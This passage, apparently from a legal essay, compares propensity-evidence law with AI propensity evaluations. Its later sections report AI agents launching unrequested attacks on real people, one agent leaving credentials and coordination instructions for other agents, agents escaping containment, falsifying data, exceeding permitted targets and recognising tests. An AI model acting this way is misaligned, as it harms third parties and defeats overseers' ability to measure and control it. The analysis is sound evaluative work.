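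Judges can also tighten their practice without an amendment to the rule. *404 Error* (Walker 2026) describes how Georgia's courts spent a decade moving away from admitting other acts freely. In *Wilson v. State*, the court demanded a clear justification that didn't depend on character. That supports leaving the rule alone, but a stricter standard makes it more important to know whether the doctrine of chances meets it.

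### Two categories or one

Australia's Evidence Act 1995 covers the two inferences in separate sections. Section 97 governs evidence that a person tends to act in a certain way. Section 98 governs evidence that events were too similar to have happened by coincidence, which is the doctrine of chances in statutory form. Each kind must have "significant probative value" before jurors may hear it. Section 101 adds a second test for evidence against criminal defendants. Several states and territories have matching laws, while Queensland kept the judge-made rules.

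New Zealand's Evidence Act 2006 classes both kinds of evidence as propensity evidence. In England, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 replaced the old exclusionary rule with a set of "gateways" for evidence of bad character. Prosecutors may use a defendant's past misconduct if it bears on an important disputed matter. These matters expressly include whether he has a propensity to commit the kind of offence charged.

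| Law | How it classes the evidence | When jurors may hear it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Rules 404(b) and 403 | Bans inferences from character but permits other purposes, including lack of accident | Unless a danger such as unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value |
| Australia, Evidence Act 1995 | Separates tendency from coincidence | If its value is significant and substantially outweighs the prejudice |
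| Australia, since the 2020 amendments | Separates tendency from coincidence | If its value is significant and outweighs the prejudice |
| New Zealand, Evidence Act 2006 | Has one category, propensity | If its value outweighs the prejudice |
| England, Criminal Justice Act 2003 | Has one category, bad character | If it bears on an important disputed matter and would not make the trial too unfair |

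Sections 97 and 98 set the same threshold, but Hamer reported in the Hearsay talk that judges in one line of decisions have demanded more of coincidence evidence because section 98 mentions "similarities". Prosecutors responded by presenting their evidence as proof of a tendency even when coincidence was the more natural argument. Hamer thinks the judges applied the stricter test to the wrong kind of evidence, because a previous conviction proves that the defendant did something bad, while a contested accusation leaves open the possibility that he is innocent of everything. Separating the two inferences therefore changed what happened at trials by moving prosecutors who could choose between them towards tendency, the inference Imwinkelried thinks more dangerous.

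It is harder to show that the separation changed what jurors heard. Hamer (2024), in *Relevance, Probative Value, and Admissibility in the Criminal Trial*, notes that the High Court of Australia used coincidence reasoning before section 98 existed. In *Perry v The Queen* (1982), the judges considered how improbable it was that several poisonings linked to the accused had happened by coincidence, and admitted evidence of some poisonings but not others.

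Courts applying the same test have reached widely different results. In *Phillips v The Queen* (2006), under the judge-made rules, the High Court considered six young women's accusations of sexual offences at or around social gatherings, nearly all within sixteen months. It called the similarities "entirely unremarkable" and refused to let the accusations support one another. According to the Hearsay talk, the defendant committed similar offences soon after his release on bail. Five years after *Phillips*, a Queensland court applied the same test in *Gregory* and admitted convictions for offences against a single boy sixteen years earlier.

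Courts have been no more consistent under the Evidence Act. In *Hughes v The Queen* (2017), a television actor faced charges involving five girls, and six other witnesses described sexual misconduct. The High Court held by four votes to three that the jury could hear it all, because the accounts showed that he took sexual opportunities with underage girls despite the risk of being caught. A year later, in *McPhillamy*, a man was accused of abusing an eleven-year-old altar boy. The court excluded his admitted abuse of two thirteen-year-old boys at a boarding school ten years earlier, because it found nothing specific enough to link the incidents.

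The disagreement about links resembles the one in *Jackson*. In *Bauer* (2018), the High Court reasoned that, without some connecting feature, evidence of an offence against one person proves only that offence, not an offence against another. In *Phillips*, the judges had gone further and held that the other women's lack of consent was irrelevant to whether a particular woman had consented. Hamer objects that the connection is obvious, because the same man was allegedly willing to use force each time. This objection uses Rothstein's argument as a reason to admit the evidence. An Australian prosecutor can rely on that willingness openly, but Rule 404(b)(1) forbids an American prosecutor from making the same inference.

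Hamer proposes a single category with New Zealand's test. Australia has adopted only part of this proposal. Its 2020 amendments kept the two categories but no longer require the value of the evidence to substantially outweigh the prejudice. In trials for child sexual offences, they also have judges presume that a sexual interest in children has significant probative value. Hamer advised the Royal Commission whose report led to these changes, so he was not a detached observer. His case also rests on individual appeals, which show that judges are inconsistent but don't show whether a single category would have led them to admit more evidence. For England, he says only that judges were receptive to the message that they should admit more.

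Queensland trial judges continued to warn jurors not to reason that the defendant was the kind of person who would commit the crime charged, even when they had admitted evidence of earlier offences to prove a tendency. Hamer calls this instruction absurd. Rothstein could make the same complaint about instructions under the doctrine of chances.

### How well a record predicts

Judges are cautious partly because they believe that people's past acts are poor predictors. In one sense, the data on reoffending support them. Annie Cossins reviewed studies that followed, for four to ten years, child sex offenders whose victims were outside the family. Hamer reported in Hearsay that between 1.5% and 26% of the offenders reoffended, with about half the studies finding a rate near 15%. Some scholars conclude that because most offenders do not reoffend, a record is better evidence of innocence than of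 guilt.

A criminal record can be strong evidence even when most people with that record do not reoffend, because its strength depends on how much more likely they are than others to commit the crime. Redmayne (2002), in *The Relevance of Bad Character*, calls this comparative propensity. If 15% of men with a certain record commit the crime again and only 0.1% of men without one ever commit it, the record is strong evidence. Redmayne compared people in England and Wales in the two years after they left custody with the general population. People with a previous conviction for any offence were 46 times as likely to commit burglary, 30 times as likely to commit robbery, 14 times as likely to commit a violent offence and 10 times as likely to commit a drug offence. The multiples were larger when the previous conviction was for the same type of crime.

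Convictions for any offence, not just the same crime, raise the figures, so there seems to be a broad tendency to break the law as well as a narrower one to commit particular crimes. Hamer quotes Redmayne's later description of offenders as "specialised generalists", who commit various crimes but favour one type. If only the same-crime figures had been high, they would have supported Rothstein's suggestion that the relevant tendency is narrower than character.

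By Bayes' theorem, a comparative propensity of 46 is also a likelihood ratio of 46, provided that an innocent defendant is no more likely to have a record than anyone else. That condition often fails, because detectives look first at people they already know. In a Queensland study of 323 child sex offenders, 21.3% had an earlier conviction for a sexual offence. If 0.5% of innocent defendants have one, the likelihood ratio is about 43, but if police attention to known offenders raises that share to 10%, the ratio is only about 2. Hamer compares the 21.3% with the 0.01% to 0.02% of Queenslanders who were in custody or under supervision for child sex offences. That exaggerates the contrast, since many more people have been convicted of a sexual offence at some time than are serving a sentence for one now.

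Redmayne considers how much the police distort the figures. In two-thirds of violent incidents in the 2000 British Crime Survey, the victim knew the offender, so detectives had less opportunity to pick a familiar suspect. DNA from a crime scene also had a 40% chance of matching a sample already on the national database, so the police could hardly have been overlooking a large class of unknown offenders, at least for crimes in which they use DNA. These facts suggest that a record is more than a sign of police attention, though they don't establish the right likelihood ratio for any particular trial.

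The data can also replace one of the invented numbers in the bathtub example. Redmayne cites American calculations by Roger Park, who found a comparative propensity of 224 for homicide. Assume that a husband who has murdered one wife is 224 times as likely as the average husband to murder the next, and that the other figures stay the same. If one other wife drowned, the chance that Smith murdered Mundy would rise from 9.1% to about 68%. With two, it would be about 94%. Park's figure is only a rough guide because it covers homicides of every kind, and a man who kills in a bar fight may be no danger to his wives. Still, it suggests that the case against Smith was strong even without the extreme concentration of danger assumed in the last row of the earlier table.

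### What jurors do with it

Judges fear that jurors give too much weight to a defendant's criminal record. The psychologist Sally Lloyd-Bostock tested this in 2000 by asking members of simulated juries, and in a separate study magistrates, to rate the likelihood of guilt from 1 to 100. Redmayne reports that, if the ratings are read as probabilities, learning of a previous conviction raised the average from 0.5 to 0.66 among jurors and from 0.4 to 0.6 among magistrates. Both increases correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 2. On Redmayne's statistics for the general population, jurors gave the record too little weight. If the police had chosen the defendant because of his record, a ratio of 2 might have been about right.

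The jurors also seemed to be predicting more than punishing. Guilty verdicts did not become more common when the earlier conviction was recent but for a different type of crime. Jurors who wanted to punish a bad man would have had little reason to care about the type of crime. But Redmayne cites contrary evidence from a Canadian study of simulated juries, in which Valerie Hans and Anthony Doob found that the other evidence "changes meaning" once jurors know about a record. If jurors read an ambiguous statement as more sinister because the defendant has a conviction, they may overvalue the record in a way that is hard to detect by asking what they made of the conviction itself.

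A larger study came from Australia's Royal Commission into child sexual abuse. In *Jury reasoning in joint and separate trials of institutional child sexual abuse*, a speech launching the study of the same name, McClellan, a judge and the Commission's chair, explained why the Commission wanted it, acknowledging that judges had built the rules largely on untested assumptions about jurors. Judges had also assumed that victims would complain at the first opportunity, until research showed that delay was common.

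Goodman-Delahunty, Cossins and Martschuk (2016) showed a videotaped trial, in ten versions with the same core evidence, to 1,029 people eligible for jury service. Some jurors saw a separate trial with one complainant, while others saw a joint trial in which three complainants accused the same man and their accounts could support one another. The versions also differed in the strength of the evidence, the number of charges and the judge's directions. According to Charles Sturt University's *Jury reasoning*, there were 90 simulated trials, which works out at eleven or twelve jurors in each.

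In *Royal Commission releases world's largest study*, the Commission reported that the juries it studied had not reasoned in a way unfairly prejudicial to the defendant. The number of complainants and witnesses did not overwhelm them, and they decided each charge on the evidence relevant to it. The study is important because jurors in joint trials hear several accusations at once, which is what most worries critics of the doctrine of chances. The Commission recommended that judges admit such evidence more readily.

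As McClellan said, a mock trial never exactly replicates a real one. Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, which may make them calmer about a man accused of abusing children. The report was also controversial, and Robinson's *Joint trials and prejudice* is a peer-reviewed critique of the study.

Even if the findings are right, they concern whether jurors keep the charges separate, but Imwinkelried needs jurors to notice how unlikely three false accusations are without drawing any conclusion about what the accused tends to do. Jurors can keep three charges separate and still believe the first boy because the accused seems to be a man who abuses boys. In an Australian joint trial with tendency evidence, that would be legitimate reasoning and not unfair prejudice.

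Lloyd-Bostock's results suggest that jurors readily draw that conclusion. A previous conviction is a proven crime, so her jurors could not have been reasoning about an improbable series of accidents. The conviction made them surer of guilt, and it could have done so only through what they inferred from it about the defendant. Real jurors also think about a defendant's past without prompting. In New Zealand research that Redmayne describes, some jurors speculated about previous convictions in every trial in which the jury had not heard whether the defendant had any. Other jurors often reminded them that the question was not relevant, so these jurors were at least trying to follow the rules.

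Jurors therefore probably don't keep the two inferences apart, though mixing them may do less harm than judges have feared. Researchers could test this more directly by telling two groups about Smith's three drowned wives and giving both Imwinkelried's instruction to consider only how unlikely so many accidents would be. Only the second group would learn that Smith had confessed to drowning Lofty. The confession adds nothing to the coincidence on Imwinkelried's account, and removes it on the Oregon Supreme Court's. If the second group were nevertheless surer than the first that Smith had murdered Mundy, its members would be relying on what he tends to do, despite the instruction.

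## Propensity as the thing to be measured in AI systems

Rule 404 stops jurors from drawing conclusions from "a person's character", but not from reasoning in the same way about a tyre, a staircase or an engine. A plaintiff who claims an engine was defective may prove other engines of the same design failed, and the jurors may conclude that this one probably failed for the same reason.

### Similar incidents and shared designs

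Lawyers call this proof other-similar-incidents evidence, and American judges admit it when the other incidents were "substantially similar" to the one on trial. In *Four Corners Helicopters v. Turbomeca* (1992), a suit over a helicopter crash, the Tenth Circuit explained that the required similarity depends on what the plaintiff wants to prove. It must be high to prove that the product was dangerous, but it can be looser to prove that the manufacturer knew of a possible defect.

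The inference about the engine depends on a tendency, as Rothstein says the doctrine of chances does. The tendency comes from the engine's design, and the plaintiff has no reason to disguise it. If the earlier engines failed because mechanics had used the wrong oil, those failures are not evidence of a bad design, and the similarity requirement is meant to exclude them.

An AI model is more like the engine than like a defendant. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers its developer sets by training it. Every copy of the model has the same weights. American judges have not settled whether an AI model is legally a product, but Rule 404 covers only persons either way. If a lawyer trying to show that a model had leaked a client's files could prove that it had leaked other people's files in similar circumstances, the lawyer could argue openly that the model tends to leak files.

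### What a propensity evaluation measures

People who test AI models spend much of their time studying propensity, the question that Rule 404 keeps from jurors. A propensity evaluation tests how often an AI system does something when it has the opportunity, rather than whether it can. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of such tests, presents this as a move from what models "can" do to what they "would" do with dangerous tools.

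The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) told several models to break into a simulated company network that its engineers had hardened against attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This older kind of test shows what the models can do when asked to attack, but not how often they would attack if nobody asked.

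Definitions of propensity in AI systems differ slightly. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without explicit teaching and conflict with the model's intended use, a definition that contains no moral judgement. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) comes closer to the language of character. It lists propensities, including "lawlessness", alongside capabilities among the sources of systemic risk.

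Evaluators measure a model's propensity by writing a scenario in which it could do the unwanted thing, running the model through it many times, classifying each run, and calculating the share that contain the behaviour. Most of the difficulty is in writing the scenario. *AM-Bench* (2026) covers ten models and 35 scenarios, and varies separately whether the model faces a threat and whether it has an opportunity to misbehave. These factors resemble motive and opportunity, the first two permitted purposes in Rule 404(b)(2). Models usually misbehaved most when both threat and opportunity were present, but the small models GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano sometimes misbehaved as much or more with the opportunity alone.

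In *PropensityBench*, OpenAI's o3 chose the dangerous option in 2.2% of standard tests and o4-mini in 7.8%, but rates rose as high as 59.3% when the researchers put models under pressure.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a propensity as a position on a scale instead of a single rate. The researchers labelled each question with the range of a trait, such as willingness to take risks, that the question calls for. They gave each model seven standing instructions, ranging from one extreme of the trait to the other, and also tested it without any instruction to find its default. They estimated the model's position each time from its pattern of right and wrong answers. Nobody could have tested George Joseph Smith this way, because no instruction would have changed his greed by a chosen amount.

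### The rate of unrequested attacks

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real targets during several security tests, including one run by AISI. AISI ran the same exercise 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

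We can't calculate Mythos 5's rate from these figures, though they look damning, because we don't know how many of the 122 runs used each model. The 19 actions in 10 runs also aren't 19 separate events, just as Martha Woods's twenty episodes weren't twenty separate coincidences. A model that has started an attack will usually take several steps to carry it through.

A propensity evaluation supplies what the incident lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes AISI's simulation of the same kind of situation. The model faces a hard security exercise in which earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to be on by accident. Other AI models simulate the outside world, so nothing the tested model does can reach a real system. The evaluators then look for supply-chain attacks that nobody asked for, in which the model tampers with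 shared software to reach the people who use it.

AISI announced on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra engaged in supply chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that would normally block this behaviour.

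The system card gives lower figures for what seems to be an earlier form of the test. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 after AISI changed them to rule the internet out more explicitly. The change in instructions explains that fall, but the difference between 12% and 29.2% may come from a new set of scenarios or a different way of counting.

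A rate of *completed* attacks also mixes propensity with capability. If GPT-5.6 Sol began as many attacks as Astra but failed at most of them, it would have a lower rate without being any better behaved. Sol failed every time on AISI's hardened network, so the 6.3% may understate how readily it attacks.

### Many runs of one set of weights

Bavli assumes that each person has one unchanging rate, which fits tests of AI systems better than it fits any defendant. Smith, for example, had changed somewhat between 1912 and 1914, because he had learned how easily a coroner's jury would accept that a death was an accident. An AI system's weights stay the same from one run to the next, and each run normally starts without memory of the others, so the five-hundredth run differs from the first only by chance.

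Running a model many times also makes the estimate of its rate depend less on how much models differ. The estimate of a manager's rate depended heavily on how much managers differ because there were only four earlier dismissals. Suppose the average model attacks in 5% of runs. By the same formula, 60 attacks in 499 runs give Astra an estimated rate of 12.0% if models differ greatly (*M* = 2) and 11.8% if they differ less (*M* = 20). Chance alone leaves a margin of about three percentage points either way.

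Evaluators with 499 runs of a model can almost ignore what other models do, which removes much of the difficulty with prior odds. Jurors in Smith's trial had to guess how many husbands are dangerous.

When the comparison with other models matters, however, a record can be of very little use. AISI tested models for cheating, defined as pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, and every model it tested tried to cheat. A log that shows cheating therefore does little to identify which model produced it, unless some models cheat much more than others.

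The assumption that runs are independent can also fail. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one Mythos 5 agent in the July exercise left its login details in a public place for other agents to find, and later left them instructions on how to coordinate. An evaluator who counted the resulting attacks as independent evidence of how often the model attacks would make the same mistake as a judge who treats copied accusations as independent. In a simulation, evaluators can prevent this dependence by isolating each run from the others.

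### Running the occasion again

A trial lawyer uses other incidents because nobody can repeat the charged act. Nobody could rerun Smith's marriage to Bessie Mundy to see how often she drowned. Researchers can do something close to this with an AI model by putting it in the same situation many times and counting how often it acts a given way.

OpenAI measured propensity on a large scale before releasing Astra. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new last turn. An automated monitor then rated the severity of what the models did from 0 to 4, where level 3 means a reasonable user would strongly object. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

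Investigators could use the same method on a single accident. Suppose an agent working for an accounting firm deletes a folder of client records. The investigators restore the conversation and files as they stood just before the deletion and run the model from there 500 times. If it deletes the folder in 150 runs, they have learned something about how the model tends to behave in that situation. If it never does, they should look harder for an intruder or a tool that behaved differently that day. A rare lapse by the model would still be possible, because 500 runs without a deletion are compatible with a true rate of 1 in 200 or even slightly more.

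Such a rerun doesn't establish who deleted the folder, but the logs may. If they do, the rate helps explain the deletion and predict the next one. If the logs are missing, the rate becomes evidence about the deletion itself, as in the doctrine of chances, except that here someone has measured the rate.

Reconstruction is imperfect and can be expensive. When OpenAI asked another model to tell the original conversations from the simulated ones, that model mistook Astra's simulation for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a flawless simulation. Astra's typical successful run on AISI's hardened network cost $429, so 500 such runs would cost more than $200,000. Shorter tests are much cheaper, but evaluators can't afford to repeat a long task as often as they would like.

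### The reasons for the ban, applied to a model

Of the reasons for excluding propensity evidence at trial, the danger of punishing people for who they are applies least to AI systems. A developer that holds back a model because it might attack something next month is acting on what the model tends to do, but its purpose is to prevent harm. If the developer is wrong, it loses some revenue, whereas a wrongful conviction can send an innocent person to prison.

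Jurors may overvalue a criminal record because they have to guess how well it predicts conduct. An evaluator has a count, so the mistake is more likely to come later, when somebody applies the number to a situation the test didn't cover. Astra's 29.2% comes from a hard security exercise with the safeguards off and an internet connection apparently left on by mistake, and even then clearer instructions made attacks rare. A newspaper reader who sees the figure could easily suppose that Astra attacks strangers in almost a third of its jobs.

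Surprise is a smaller danger for a developer than for a defendant, because the developer has the model and its records and can repeat an outsider's test if the outsider explains it. OpenAI had a chance to do this with the findings it printed in its system card. Outsiders are more likely to lack information. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and high-volume access with visible reasoning on only two of them. A customer harmed by a model will usually know less than Apollo did.

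Evidence of other incidents can distract a court, which has limited time to decide about one act. Evaluators have no charged act to be distracted from. But when a party offers a model's measured rate of a behavior as evidence, the problem returns as a trial within a trial. Experts will disagree about whether the simulation was realistic, and jurors may spend a week on AISI's scenario before they consider what happened to the plaintiff.

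Bavli also thinks the ban on character-propensity reasoning protects a person's chance to change. An AI model doesn't improve by resolving to do better. Its developer can retrain it and run the old test again to see whether the rate of the behaviour has fallen, so nobody has to take the improvement on trust. However, if the developer trained the model against a known test, the training may have removed only the behaviour that the test detects.

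### Where a measured rate can mislead

The same two models have been through several tests, with conflicting results about which model behaves worse. Besides AISI's simulation and the replayed coding tasks, they have taken a test that OpenAI built after the July attack on the software platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's own agents had broken out of an evaluation. This test gives models difficult or impossible tasks and records whether they go beyond their permitted targets. Apollo gave the models a simulated research job on the welfare of AI systems and counted the runs in which they falsified data.

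| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond permitted targets on a hard or impossible task | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: serious flag in a replayed coding task | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Apollo: falsified data in a simulated research job | 36% | 0.17% |

Suppose an unrequested attack came from one of these two models, and each was equally likely beforehand. AISI's rates give a likelihood ratio of 4.6 in favour of Astra being the source, which makes the probability 82%. The rates in OpenAI's test of permitted targets would make it certain that Sol was the source. Both calculations are correct, so arithmetic alone cannot identify the source. An investigator also has to decide which test more closely resembles the attack, which is the similarity requirement from the helicopter case.

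The disagreement also suggests that models don't have anything as general as a character. Each of the ten models in *AM-Bench* had a different profile of weaknesses. A model that is careful with data may be reckless with networks, so it is safer to report Astra's rate in a given kind of situation than to describe how well Astra behaves in general.

Even within one kind of situation, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the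 model either way.

Recognising a test can make the measured rate too low or too high. If Astra behaves well only when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them, its real rate of misconduct is twice the measured one. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate is no guide to its conduct elsewhere. In AISI's simulation, the 29.2% might instead overstate what Astra would do to real people, because a model that realises the victims are imaginary may be more likely to harm them. Help Net Security reports that AISI regards this as the main limitation of its results, though AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

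Testers can't settle the matter by reading the model's reasoning either, because it may omit the model's suspicion or include a false one. In earlier incidents, agents had described real parts of their surroundings as simulated.

Published transcripts bring a further risk, because evaluators tend to print the striking ones. According to the system card, Astra's reasoning considered the scope of the exercise in every run that AISI examined for this purpose, but those runs came from a subset more likely to produce out-of-scope behaviour. Applying that figure to all runs would be like inferring a nurse's conduct from shifts that an investigator had already marked as suspicious. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) took explicit measures against this kind of circularity in its study of unsanctioned behaviour.

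A measured rate also applies to only one version of a model. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack in AISI's simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol did so occasionally, and GPT-6 Astra did so often, so the family name is a poor guide. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network in a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. That shows the newer model is a more capable attacker, but its propensity to attack unasked could be higher or lower than in September, and only another propensity evaluation could establish which.

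### Confusion and intent

A high rate may mean that a model readily breaks rules, or that it misunderstands them. The July incident contains evidence for both readings. OpenAI explained that the instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, while AISI had deliberately provided a live internet connection so that agents could download tools. An agent might wonder whether a stranger's software on a public website was part of the exercise. According to iTnews, one Mythos 5 agent reasoned that the website was probably real, but apparently still thought the developers were part of the exercise. AISI asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

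In the simulation, Astra often asked for permission before acting and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took that reply as permission and went ahead, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. A person who did that would have trouble claiming an honest mistake. But Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so a model that asks and then misuses the answer may be more cautious than they were in one respect and worse in another.

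The study by Järviniemi and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to separate the two explanations. They changed twelve features in eleven test environments and measured the effect on 23 models. Six of the features were strategic, meaning they would influence a scheming model, and six were not. The two groups explained the models' behaviour about equally well, and strategic features did not become more influential as models became more capable. *AM-Bench* reports a similar finding for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which misbehaved in 54.6% of runs with both a threat and an opportunity, though only 30% of its responses showed full reasoning about the situation.

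So some of what evaluators record as misconduct is probably closer to Wigmore's nervous beginner with a gun than to his marksman. The distinction hardly matters to the person who is hit, and an agent that misreads its instructions in one run out of eight needs to be kept away from live networks whatever the reason. But it does matter to whoever has to fix the model. The fall from 60 attacks to 2 suggests that clear instructions prevent most of Astra's attacks, though we would also expect some fall if the attacks were intentional, since even a willing rule-breaker may hesitate at an express prohibition.

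### People and companies on trial

Rule 404 still protects the people involved. Suppose prosecutors charge a security consultant with ordering his AI agent to attack a rival, and he says the agent did it unasked. In his account, the agent is like the faulty water heater in the bathtub example, an innocent cause that can repeat. He will want the jurors to hear how often the model attacks without orders, and Rule 404 does not bar this evidence, because the tendency he wants to prove isn't a person's.

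The rate at which the model attacks without being asked could decide the case. Assume that 1 consultant in 1,000 would order such an attack whenever he used the agent, and that the agent would always obey. If the model attacks unasked in 12% of sessions like this consultant's, the chance that he ordered this attack is below 1%. If it does so in 0.4% of them, the chance is 20%, and if it does so in 1 in 100,000, the chance is 99%. A rate measured in testing would be useful here only if the test resembled his sessions, down to the wording of his instructions.

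Suppose his agent attacked in each of three sessions. If it attacks unasked in 0.4% of sessions, the chance that he ordered the attacks rises from 20% to more than 99.9%. If it does so in 12% of sessions, the chance is about 37%. Prosecutors who offered the other two attacks as evidence would be using the doctrine of chances in its old form and asking jurors to infer that he is a man who orders attacks. The ban applies to that inference, as it did to the one about Smith, even though jurors could accept the same reasoning about his software without hesitation.

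The ban on character evidence gives companies some protection too. The court in *Becker* applied it to an employer, a chemical company. A plaintiff suing an AI developer could therefore prove under the product rules that the model tends to attack, but could not argue that the developer was probably careless with this model because it was careless with its last one. The plaintiff could still offer an incident involving the earlier model to show that the developer knew of the danger.

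Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together the incidents of 2026 although the failures were different. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. If he is right, lawyers will find it harder to argue that the incidents form a series too long to be bad luck. Martin thought the incidents had one failure in common, which was that nobody was monitoring the agents. Rule 406 admits evidence of an organisation's routine practice, so a plaintiff might try to prove that a developer routinely tested without monitoring. But the plaintiff would need evidence from many of that developer's own tests, and the incidents on Martin's list are spread over four organisations.
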